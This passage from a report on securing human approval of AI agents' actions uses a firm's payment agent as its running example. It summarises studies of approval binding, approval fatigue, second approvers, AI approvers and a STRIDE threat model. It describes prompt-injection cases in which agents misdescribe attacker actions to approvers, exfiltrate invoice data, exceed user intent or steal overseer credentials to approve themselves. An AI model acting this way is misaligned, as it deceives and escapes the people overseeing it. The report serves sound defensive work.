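**Have the approver's device sign.** The manager's phone or hardware key holds a private key k that never leaves it. After she has read the page and confirmed, the device signs the hash together with the request's unique number:

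s = Sign(k, (h, id)).

ASU does this with passkeys, a common way of logging in without a password. In an ordinary login, the website sends a random challenge and the device signs it. ASU puts a commitment to h into the challenge, so the signature that proves the manager's identity also identifies the payment. This is stricter than the European rule, since the EBA does not require the payer's own device to compute the code. But the device does not display what it signs, so the manager still depends on the page to show her the correct payment. The firm should host that page where neither the agent nor anyone in the payments channel can change it.

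**The gateway executes the stored call once.** It runs the copy of Δ that it stored, even if the agent has since submitted something different. It marks the approval as used in the same operation that releases the payment, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed. The approval should also expire (after 15 minutes in the UT Austin example). When the software rechecks the approver list just before acting, it should also check that the invoice is still unpaid and the supplier's account has not changed.

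If the connection to the bank fails just after the gateway releases the payment, the gateway can't determine whether the money went out. It should check the payment's reference number with the bank before retrying. Otherwise it might pay the shelving company twice, for a total of $36,000.

The firm stores Δ, the signature, the time and the bank's answer. Anyone who has the manager's public key, which is safe to share, can later check that her device signed this payment. A secret shared between her device and the server would not settle a dispute, because the server could have produced the approval itself. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an internet draft that is not yet a standard, proposes a common format for such records and also uses a key that only the approver holds. An earlier version, *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), warns that a receipt alone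 cannot prove that no other system used the same approval. If the firm had two payment systems, they would need to share one list of used approvals.

Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols or finds attacks on them. Tamarin proved that the software executes only what the approver agreed to, under three assumptions: the approver decides from the trusted part of the page, nobody else can register the first key in her name, and the page shows the same call that it sends to her device. When they dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. The firm's two-person rule for issuing hardware keys supports the second assumption, but no signature can prove that the manager read the page, as the first requires.

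### Google's and Microsoft's designs

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same idea to shopping. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an agent finds the goods, and the merchant signs a "checkout" that fixes the goods and terms of the purchase. The agent passes it to a "trusted surface", which displays it to the user and obtains signatures on two documents called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and the Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the money that it may pay for them. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, so the agent can't use either for a different purchase. AP2 forbids the trusted surface from using a language model.

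The user can also approve limits in advance and leave. The agent then signs the final purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check that the purchase falls within those limits. AP2 recommends that such an approval expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not use the approval for another purchase unless it has received a rejection for the previous one.

The example firm could approve a repeated bill this way, for example up to $2,000 for cleaning in December, payable only to the account on file. The European regulation similarly ties the approval to a maximum when nobody knows the final amount at the start. An approval with limits is less exact than approving one call, so the firm should always specify the account number. ASU also lets a user allow similar actions later, but keeps recipients and accounts fixed.

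Microsoft's design is part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, which it released as open-source software in April (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft adopted the approval design in June, and Kodathala and colleagues describe it as very close to ASU in how it ties an approval to an action. The software puts the action in a standard form, hashes it, uses the approval once and refuses to act if a check fails. It also doesn't accept a language model's output as a human approval. Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records* lists related choices for the whole toolkit, such as refusing an action when an error prevents a policy check.

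| | AP2 | Microsoft's approval design |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Purchases by shopping agents | Agents' actions in general |
| What the approval covers | One checkout, or purchases within set limits | One action |
| Who writes the display | A trusted surface with no language model | Left to the builder |
| Does the approver sign the action? | Yes | No |
| Record | Signed mandates and receipts | A log that links each entry to earlier ones by hash |

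Microsoft's design suits the example firm better because the firm's agent also changes supplier records and sends email. The firm itself would have to add a trusted display and the manager's signature.

One AP2 feature, the merchant's signature, would help against business email compromise. If the shelving company signed its invoices, including the account number, with a key that the firm already had on file, software could reject an invoice with an altered account number before the manager saw it. Few small suppliers are likely to sign invoices this way today. According to AP2, work on its core specification is continuing at FIDO, the industry group behind passkeys. Wider support may therefore come later.

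### How much a trusted display helped

Binding worked as expected in Kodathala and colleagues' tests. Scripted attempts to change or reuse an approval after it was given succeeded every time when the approval did not name the call, but never succeeded against ASU.

They then tested what happens when the agent lies before the approver answers. They used 609 combinations of an office task and a planted attack from AgentDojo, the set of simulated jobs that the CaMeL researchers also used. The agent claimed to be carrying out the user's task while requesting the attacker's action. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the approver saw the agent's description, but only 3% of the time when the approver saw a display written by trusted software. All of the attacks that still succeeded used actions that the rules allowed without approval.

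The approver in this test was a program that compared the whole display with the task and never got tired, so a person would probably do worse. Against a second simulated approver, which accepted the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the attack succeeded 54% of the time even with ASU's display. Removing the explanation cut that to 5%. The firm should leave the agent's explanation off the approval page, or at least make the manager open it separately.

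Showing the approver only some of an action's details was also risky. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with a simulated approver that sometimes missed differences. The attack succeeded 6% of the time with a full display and 20% of the time with one that showed only the payee and the amount, as in European payments. A payment display also has no place to show a harmful attachment or an extra recipient that an injected email might contain.

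Some agent products already send approval requests to another AI model, so Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 current models from nine companies as approvers. Each judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked similar. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted display. Every model did better with the trusted display.

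They also refused 16% of the harmless requests, but none when they judged from the descriptions. Most of these refusals occurred because the researchers had written test messages with placeholder text instead of a real report, and the models objected to sending it. Without those cases, the rate would have been about 2%. The firm should expect some extra refusals, since a fuller display gives an approver more to question.

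In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, a separate phone for approvals did measurably no better than a trusted display on the agent's own machine, apart from a few results that they traced to a different feature. But they never tampered with that display, so they didn't test the attack that a phone is meant to protect against. The argument for a phone is that it should still work after someone has taken over the agent's machine, and that its signature lets an outsider check the approval later.

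The approvers were all simulated, and they missed differences at rates the researchers had assumed. The tests are good evidence that a trusted display shows an approver the necessary facts, but they can't show how often a busy finance manager would notice a wrong account number.

### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

Even a manager who reads everything can approve a harmful action if the harm depends on earlier steps. In the simplest case, the agent splits a large payment into small ones. ASU can limit the number and total value of actions over a period, and require a new approval once the agent reaches the limit. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, splitting succeeded in every trial without such a limit and in none with it.

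Risk can also depend on where information came from, which adding up amounts does not detect. In Microsoft's example, an agent with access to Slack can normally post a meeting summary safely, but doing so may be dangerous after the agent has read a confidential document. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) similarly argues that checks on single actions are necessary but that some risks depend on the sequence of actions.

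*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that could easily occur in the example firm. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. An instruction injected into a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. The software could bind the approval to this exact call and still send what the user had forbidden.

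Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent actually does and tracks the origin of each file. If the agent makes file z from sources z₁ to zₖ, then z inherits the recorded ancestry of all of them:

L(z) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ).

This monitor works much like Biba's trust levels but also keeps the individual sources. Before a consequential action, it compares the likely effect with the user's original instruction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation or unknown. "Unknown" means that part of the file's history is missing, which the monitor does not treat as a sign of safety.

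The approval page quotes the original instruction and shows the exact transfer. Above the buttons is a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events this statement is based on. The page does not label the transfer a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction.

To test the page, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four interfaces. Each person decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions.

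| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, user's instruction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Reviewers who saw the exact tool call still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests, partly because their interface left out the user's instruction. Without it, they often couldn't know what the user had forbidden. Adding the instruction and the log helped, but reviewers took much longer.

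The comparison between the last two interfaces tests the new page most directly, because both showed the same facts. After adjusting for task type, task length and request order, the researchers estimated that the new page reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the page may have had no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

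The study had 20 people per interface, so it could detect only large differences. Its volunteers also expected trouble more often than a finance manager would, since half of the requests they saw were harmful. A manager who sees one false request a year may pay less attention.

The monitor had a clearer effect when it blocked actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues ran two agents, built on small language models, through 120 harmful runs each. Blocking reduced the number of runs in which the agents carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. It also led each agent to complete four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

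Those results depended on complete records. When the monitor received only part of the agent's history and blocked every unknown case, the share of legitimate runs completed fell to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknown cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The example firm should therefore route all the agent's work with files, including work in shared folders, through software that records it.

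The firm can use the same idea for changes to supplier records. The approval page could show the date of the last change to the call-back phone number beside a request to change the shelving company's bank account. The manager could then see whether the employee had followed the 60-day rule for contact details.

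## Too many requests, and whether a second approver helps

An approval page can show the finance manager the exact account, where the account number came from and when the supplier's phone number last changed, but this doesn't protect the firm if she clicks "approve" without reading it. The seventh premise in the argument for approval is that the approver was paying attention. An agent that asks for approval often enough can make her less attentive, even if nobody intends it to.

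### Fatigue, deception and excessive trust

Approval fatigue means that people check requests less carefully when they have many to approve. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes reviewers who approve requests without inspecting them because there is too much to inspect.

Sending fewer requests would not help a deceived manager, who may read every line and still believe it.

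Fatigue also differs from excessive trust in automation, which psychologists call automation bias. A manager who believes the agent doesn't make mistakes may skip the check even on the first request of the morning. A break might restore a tired approver's attention, but it wouldn't persuade this manager to check. All three problems leave the same "yes" in the log, so the firm can't tell from that alone which one it has.

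### How often people accept prompts, and what they miss

Much of the evidence on fatigue comes from programmers, whose coding agents may ask for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%.

Most of these prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so even a careful user would accept nearly all of them. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence of either carelessness or trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. Software should not treat repeated approval as a sign that the user no longer wants to be asked.

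Anthropic ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop is consistent with fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Fatigue within the session can't explain why about 83% approved the command early on. Some testers may have already had a habit of approving prompts, and others may have seen little reason to protect a test system that wasn't theirs. A developer guarding her own company's database might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the study compared people with Anthropic's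 own automated check.

Tired users may also turn off approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files. In 80 of them, the software had approved the agent's actions automatically, often because users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect was unclear.

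People also miss problems when they have little to review. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people each did three tasks with an AI agent, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. The researchers had tampered with what the agent read, remembered or did. Among participants who saw only a general warning at the start, 8.6% later said they had noticed something unusual or weren't sure whether they had. The share was 20% with a reminder beside each answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. Only 2.7% could correctly describe the attack.

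Three tasks are unlikely to exhaust anyone, so excessive trust is a better explanation than fatigue. Before the tasks, 97% of participants had reported at least moderate trust in AI agents. But Li and colleagues recorded what participants reported noticing but not what they approved. A participant could have rejected a bad answer without suspecting that anyone had tampered with the agent. The interrupting alert also depends on software that can recognise suspicious output.

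### Many requests and many approvers

Even a very careful approver becomes unreliable if enough false requests reach her. Suppose that the finance manager carelessly approves a false request only 2% of the time, which is far better than Anthropic's testers did. If fifty false requests reach her over several years, and each outcome is independent of the others, the chance that she approves at least one is

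1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

In practice, her decisions aren't independent. She might become more suspicious after catching a bad request, which would lower the figure, or tired after a long run of genuine ones, which would raise it.

The same arithmetic applies to a single request that many people may accept. If any one of ten approvers can accept it, and each would do so carelessly 2% of the time, the chance of a careless approval is

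1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If all 60 members of the payments channel could approve, it would be about 70%. Adding people who can each approve a request alone therefore weakens the check, even if each is as careful as the manager.

This calculation assumes that everyone sees the request and that it stays open after one person refuses. If the first answer decided the request, the risk would be closer to that of a single approver. But people who don't read the request can answer fastest, so careless people would decide more of the requests. The firm can avoid both problems by sending each request to one named manager and closing it after any refusal.

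### Requiring a second approver

Requiring two people to approve each request should make false requests less likely to get through. Suppose a false request deceives each approver with probability 0.2. If they judge it independently, it deceives both with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, a fivefold reduction.

The improvement shrinks if the second approver copies the first. Let q be the chance that each is deceived when judging alone, and c the share of cases in which the second simply follows the first. The chance that a false request passes both is then

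q × (c + (1 − c)q).

With q at 0.2 and c at 0.5, this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The second approver still helps, but the risk is three times what the simple calculation gave. If she always follows the first, the risk stays at 0.2.

A second approval also creates more work. At the example firm, both managers would have to review every large payment instead of dividing them up. If the extra work made them less careful, q would rise. With c at 0.5, the second approver would stop being worthwhile once q passed about 0.31, because the pair would then approve more false requests than one manager with the lighter workload.

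Experiments show that people sometimes leave work to a partner, which psychologists call social loafing. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count each made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the pairs did no better. When participants with a partner expected feedback on their own performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pairs then had an advantage.

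A later study, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), was more encouraging. People searched images resembling mammograms for a hidden letter, as either the first or second inspector. In one experiment, second inspectors could not see what the first had marked, and they showed no sign of loafing. In the other, they saw marks that seemed to come from a very reliable partner, and they spent about 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors.

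In the last quarter of the second experiment, the marks stopped appearing, as if the reliable partner had become tired. Pairs found 67% of the targets in that part, while people working alone found 36%. Pairs also raised more false alarms. Seeing the first person's answer therefore changed how people worked, but it didn't cancel the benefit of a second look. The participants had only one task, though, while a finance manager probably has several at once. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people with several tasks at once checked substantially less when they could see a reliable partner's verdict.

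Hospitals have long used double-checks, often requiring two nurses to verify a high-risk drug before giving it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of this practice. Nurses sometimes carried out more than 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. The second nurse usually already knew the answer she was supposed to confirm, and such checks brought no significant benefit. Interruptions, time pressure and the lack of an available colleague made nurses less likely to follow the rule.

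The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to check a match before anyone acts on it in remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14, they must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must separately verify and confirm the match. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. The word "separately" suggests independent checks, but the article does not expressly forbid showing the second person the first person's answer.

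The example firm could easily hide the first manager's decision until the second has answered, but their decisions would still not be independent if both compared the payment with the same false supplier record. The firm would gain more by giving them different evidence. One could check the invoice against the order, while the other checked the account number against the one the supplier had confirmed by phone.

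### Two approvers who both gain

A second approver is also supposed to deter dishonesty, since a dishonest approver would need an accomplice. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in a bribery game. One player could send money to an official, who could keep it and return a favour that cost other people more than the two gained. In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two officials had to agree. If the two still disagreed after exchanging messages for a minute, the software chose the honest option, so either could veto a corrupt deal.

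With one official, 25% of possible deals went through. With two, 47% went through when each received the full bribe and 42% when they shared it. If two such officials had decided independently, the figure would have been about 6%. Schikora's explanation is that pairs were better at working out what would be profitable over ten rounds with the same briber, and that this crowded out concern for other people.

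Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, found a similar effect with dice. Two people each rolled a die in private and reported the number, and both earned money if the numbers matched. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but these pairs reported a match 82% of the time. People who made both rolls alone reported a match 55% of the time. When the second player received a fixed payment whatever the result, reported matches fell to about 42%.

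These were games with small stakes, no risk of punishment and, in the dice game, no obvious victim. The results also vary with the design. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), requiring two people on the briber's side to agree made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. In the criminal cases from CERT, another insider knowingly took part in only about 8% of the frauds for which this was known. A second approver therefore probably still makes theft harder, but doesn't guarantee honesty.

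The dice experiment also suggests choosing an approver who gains nothing from the decision. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that people not oversee output they benefit from. A manager whose bonus depends on opening the warehouse on time should not approve the shelving invoice. The firm could also vary who gives the second approval, perhaps by training a third person, so a dishonest supplier can't count on dealing with the same pair every month.

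### AI models as approvers

An AI model can act as an approver without getting tired after fifty requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans since August 2026, a separate model checks risky actions before they run. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text the agent has read. This makes it harder for a misled agent to persuade the approver to allow an action.

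In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It did less well on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted, missing 17% of them. That is about nine cases, too few for a precise estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

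That is a failure of authorisation rather than of attention, so an AI approver should look for a recorded approval of the exact call instead of inferring consent from the conversation. It also needs a trusted display. The AI approvers that Kodathala and colleagues tested did much worse without one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems.

A second approver helps little if it is a copy of the first. If two approvers each missed 17% of harmful actions independently, both would miss about 3%. Two copies of the same model given the same request will mostly make the same mistakes, so the share that both miss stays much closer to 17%. Project Vend's AI supervisor shared many of the shopkeeper's weaknesses for this reason. A model from another company may help more, but separately trained models can also fail on the same difficult cases. Giving the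 two models different evidence, as with the two finance managers, is likely to help more than using a different company's model.

Some systems let a model approve the easy requests and send the rest to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this design and two others with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The model correctly sent all seven to the participants, who approved 46% of them. Screening reduced the prompts from 18 to 10, but protection still depended on the participants' decisions.

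*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) points out that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and sanctioned, but when an agent approves it, nobody is responsible unless the organisation assigns someone. If the example firm used a model to approve small payments, it should name a manager who answers for those decisions, regularly reviews a sample of them and can switch the model off.

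### When the alarms are false

An approver can also fail by refusing too many requests. Hossain and colleagues found that reviewers who saw more evidence approved fewer harmful requests, but also slightly fewer legitimate ones. A false refusal delays a payment or leads to an unnecessary phone call. If false refusals are common enough, people stop taking refusals seriously.

Anthropic reports that auto mode's fast first filter, used alone, wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the real cases of overreach. Adding a slower check of everything the filter flagged cut the wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. If an agent made 10,000 ordinary tool calls and ten harmful ones, the filter alone would raise about 850 false alarms and catch about nine of the harmful calls. With the slower check, there would be about 40 false alarms and eight catches. The filter alone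 would flag about one more harmful call, but a person who had to search through 850 false alarms would probably miss more than one.

People can cause the same problem, even if they can't approve anything. In the example firm, any member of the payments channel can write that an account looks wrong. If the managers stop every payment that someone questions, a contractor with a grudge could hold up the firm's bills for weeks. If they learn to ignore him, they may also ignore a colleague who has noticed a real fraud. None of the experiments on approvers tested deliberate false alarms, so the case for particular fixes rests on reasoning.

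The firm can limit the damage by deciding in advance what an alarm does. A question about an account should hold only the affected payment, and only until an employee has phoned the supplier. If the supplier confirms the account, the software can release the payment and record the result, so that repeating the same claim without new evidence doesn't stop payment again. Alarms about other matters can go to the person outside the finance team who receives concerns, without stopping anything automatically.

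The firm should look at whether an employee keeps repeating claims that a check has already settled, and should not punish whoever has raised the most alarms. This would be fairer, because an employee who checks many invoices will naturally question more of them. The bank that waited for a twelfth complaint about missing deposits also shows the danger of ignoring reports. Even when someone does keep repeating settled claims, the firm should limit their power to delay payments but still let them report concerns.

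### Asking less often, and asking the right person

Sending fewer requests is the most obvious remedy for fatigue, but it matters which requests are removed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes a trade-off between the main methods. "Always allow" saves the most effort but quietly expands what the agent can do. Letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, limits the damage if the sandbox is set up correctly. Screening requests by risk could provide both fewer prompts and good security. The paper found no product that did this, although auto mode now comes close.

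Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. In one design in Yan's study, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with about 60% when they had to approve every action separately.

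Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. When the questions came, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action separately. Yan could not establish why. Some of the actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, and Yan added some participants to the rule-setting group without random assignment. The result still suggests that a firm should not count "ask first" as protection until it has tested how people answer.

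**Risk tiers.** The example firm can let the agent read files and draft messages freely, apply fixed rules to small payments, and send large payments to one manager. Changes of bank details would need two approvers with different evidence. If the firm has five large payments a week and 30 changes of bank details a year, the managers receive about 290 requests a year, or slightly more than one each working day. At the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took with the most useful page, these would take less than a minute a day, while 200 requests a day would take almost two hours.

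Batching requests into a single session each afternoon would interrupt the managers less than requests scattered through the day. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests, which may mean that people look harder at fewer, larger decisions, but they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. A batch should show every payee, account and amount, and the manager should be able to refuse one payment without refusing the rest. Changes to bank details should be reviewed separately, because one false change is easy to overlook among twenty ordinary payments.

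**Request limits and lockouts.** A gate should count refusals so that repeating a request does not eventually get it approved, as happened with the login prompts in the Uber breach. Auto mode stops the agent after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and asks a person. After one practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still kept to the limit. The firm's software should treat a new attempt to pay the same invoice as the same request, even if the agent changes the wording or the tool.

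After two refusals, the software could block further requests about that invoice until a manager has investigated. Blocking the whole agent would be riskier, because a supplier could stop everyone's payments by sending a few bad invoices. The firm also needs a limit on how many requests can wait at once. When the queue is full or nobody answers in time, the software should keep the payment on hold and alert a deputy. Nguyen and colleagues warn against systems that approve requests by default when time runs out.

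**Assigned approval.** When a request goes to "anyone in finance", each manager may assume that the other will read it. *Making better decisions in groups*, a research review, reports that social loafing increases with group size and when people think nobody can identify their contribution. The software should therefore name one manager for each request, record her decision under her name and later show her whether it was right. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between tasks to prevent fatigue. The two managers could switch between approver and deputy each week.

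At one request a day, the managers' main difficulty may be that false requests are so rare. Cymek notes that people often miss targets they rarely see, which is why airports insert fake images of weapons among real baggage scans. The firm could similarly have an outside accountant add, every month or so, a false payment request that the software would never carry out. The managers should know that these tests happen but not when, and the accountant should privately tell each manager which tests that manager caught or missed.

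## A threat model for one approval workflow

The accountant's test requests can show whether the two finance managers read what they approve, but not whether the help desk would give a stranger a manager's new hardware key. Each premise in the argument for approval needs its own checks, and the example firm can't build them all at once. To help decide where to start, it can use a threat model, a structured account of who might attack a system, by what route, and what would stop them.

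Ditz and colleagues, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security and two research institutions, wrote a general threat model for human oversight of AI. They treat the overseers, their software and the AI system as one computer application, which lets them use a standard method from computer security. An analyst draws a diagram of the system and lists what needs protection, then looks for threats, chooses countermeasures, and checks whether anything is missing.

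### Drawing the workflow

The drawing is a data-flow diagram, which shows who sends information to whom. In the general version, users send input to an AI system and receive its output. Overseers use their own software to monitor the system and can intervene. Management gives the overseers instructions, and an outside advisory board gives them guidelines. Users can also report problems directly to the overseers.

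In the example firm, the users are the staff and suppliers whose messages the payment agent reads, and the overseers are the finance managers. The overseers' software consists of the approval page, the supplier records and the log. The chief executive is the overseers' management. The outside accountant most resembles the advisory board, because they can recommend changes but not make them.

The analyst then marks the privilege boundaries, where information passes between parties with different rights. The shelving company's invoice crosses one when the agent reads it, because the agent can make payments and the supplier can't. Ditz and colleagues also count the right to intervene as a privilege, so another boundary lies between the agent and the managers who can stop it.

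The things to protect include the overseers' login credentials, users' data and four conditions for effective oversight, which Ditz and colleagues take from earlier research:

- Access to knowledge means that overseers know enough about the system and about what will happen if they step in.
- Power to intervene means that their decisions change what the system does.
- Self-control means that overseers decide their own actions. Fatigue and threats can both undermine it, and so can a thief who logs in as the overseer.
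- Fitting intentions means that they want to do the job properly. A bribe can change this, and poor working conditions can slowly wear it down.

These conditions cover most of the seven premises. A deceived manager lacks knowledge. She lacks power if the agent can change a bank record without asking her, or switch accounts after she approves a payment. A stolen account and exhaustion affect self-control, and a manager who takes part in a fraud has the wrong intentions.

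None of the four conditions covers the second premise, that the person is authorised to give the approval. The contractor could meet all four. He might understand the shelving payment, act freely, mean well and, because of faulty software, have the power to stop it. He would still have no right to approve it. The conditions describe what makes a good overseer once the organisation has decided who the overseers are. The firm therefore also has to protect the approver list and the power to change it.

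### What a shared channel adds

The general diagram has separate arrows for what users send to the AI system, what users report to the overseers, what the system shows the overseers, and what the overseers tell the system to do. In the payments channel, all four are messages in the same list. When the contractor writes that the shelves are up, the agent may treat the message as input and the manager may treat it as a report. If he writes "yes", carelessly written software may treat it as an overseer's decision.

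The workflow would keep these flows apart without closing the channel if it put approvals on a separate page, checked who may instruct the agent, and labeled everything else with its source.

A shared channel also has more ways in. Ditz and colleagues name three general entry points: the users' login, the overseers' login and management's access. A list of logins would miss the shelving company, whose emails reach the channel through a mail rule. But in their worked example, a clinic where an AI system helps doctors diagnose eye diseases from scans, they count the patient as an entry point because the patient sits in front of the scanner. The firm should likewise list every route by which text can reach the agent or the managers, including mail rules, shared folders and web forms.

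The general model has exit points, where information leaves, such as the AI system's output and the overseers' reports to management. In the example firm, an approval request posted in the channel is also an exit point, because 60 people can read the payment details.

Another problem at the clinic is that doctors both use the AI system for diagnosis and oversee it, so a doctor who oversees it properly may have to reveal their own medical error. The example firm could easily have the same problem, since a finance manager could ask the agent to pay a bill and then approve the payment herself. Ditz and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight, with power divided between different parties. In the firm, the software should send any payment that one manager requested to the other manager for approval.

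### Six classes of threat

Ditz and colleagues look for threats using STRIDE, a checklist that two Microsoft employees published in 1999. Its name comes from the initials of six classes of threat.

| Class | Example in the payment workflow | Check that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A thief approves a payment from a manager's account | A fresh login with her hardware key |
| Tampering | Someone gets a false bank account into a supplier's record | A call to the supplier and approval of the change |
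| Repudiation | A manager approves a false payment and removes it from the log | A log that neither manager can edit |
| Information disclosure | A channel member passes invoice details to a criminal | A page for these details that only the managers can open |
| Denial of service | So many requests arrive that nobody can check them | A limit on the queue, with unanswered payments on hold |
| Elevation of privilege | The contractor gets his account onto the approver list | Agreement from two people for each new approver |

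In security engineering, "repudiation" usually means that someone can deny an action afterwards. Ditz and colleagues use it more broadly for forbidden actions that a system may fail to trace, including those that overseers take because of bribes or threats. An honest, attentive manager who is threatened may approve a payment she knows is false. Separation of duties helps because the person making the threat would also have to influence a second approver. The firm could also let each manager hold a payment while her screen shows it as approved.

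The general model covers denial-of-service attacks, in which attackers flood a server or network with traffic. In the clinic, such an attack could disable the doctors' oversight software while the scanner kept working, so examinations could continue without effective oversight. The example firm should prevent the same failure by making every payment that needs approval wait while the approval page is down. An attacker can also flood the managers with requests, which may take less skill than overloading a server.

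Ditz and colleagues also consider an agent that steals an overseer's credentials and approves its own actions. A hardware key that the manager carries protects against this, provided the software accepts no weaker form of login.

Ditz and colleagues list intrusion detection, encryption, network management, openness about what the system contains, training, and red teaming, in which testers imitate attackers. They call this a minimal set of countermeasures and leave measuring its effectiveness to future research. Several of the measures are designed to stop outsiders who break in or intercept messages, so they would do little about the contractor, who is allowed to read and write in the channel. Training overseers to recognise deception may also help only a little, given its small effect in the hospital trial. The example firm would benefit most from adding a call to a known number and a second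 approver who has different evidence.

### What each role could do

A threat model for a particular firm also has to identify who could carry out each threat. The table below pairs each low-privilege role with the premise it endangers most, although most roles endanger more than one. The precedents are real events or experiments from earlier sections.

| Role | Can write to | Premise most at risk | Closest precedent | Control | Remaining risk |
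|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help-desk worker | Passwords and login keys | 1: the approval came from the manager | Clorox says its help desk reset passwords for an intruder | Two people approve each reset, and the manager's approval rights pause | A good impostor may deceive both people |
| Contractor | Payments channel | 2: the approver may approve | The agent Ash got confirmation for a drastic step from someone who was not its owner | Software checks every answer against the approver list | He can still give a false report about the delivery |
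| Shelving supplier | Invoices, emails and, through the mail rule, the channel | 3: nobody deceived the approver | Criminals sent false bank details from real suppliers' mailboxes | An employee calls a number already on file before any change | Someone at the supplier may confirm a false account |
| Junior employee | Purchase orders | 4: the people she relies on are honest | Two credit union employees altered credit reports for money | Different people confirm the order and the delivery | Colleagues may work together |
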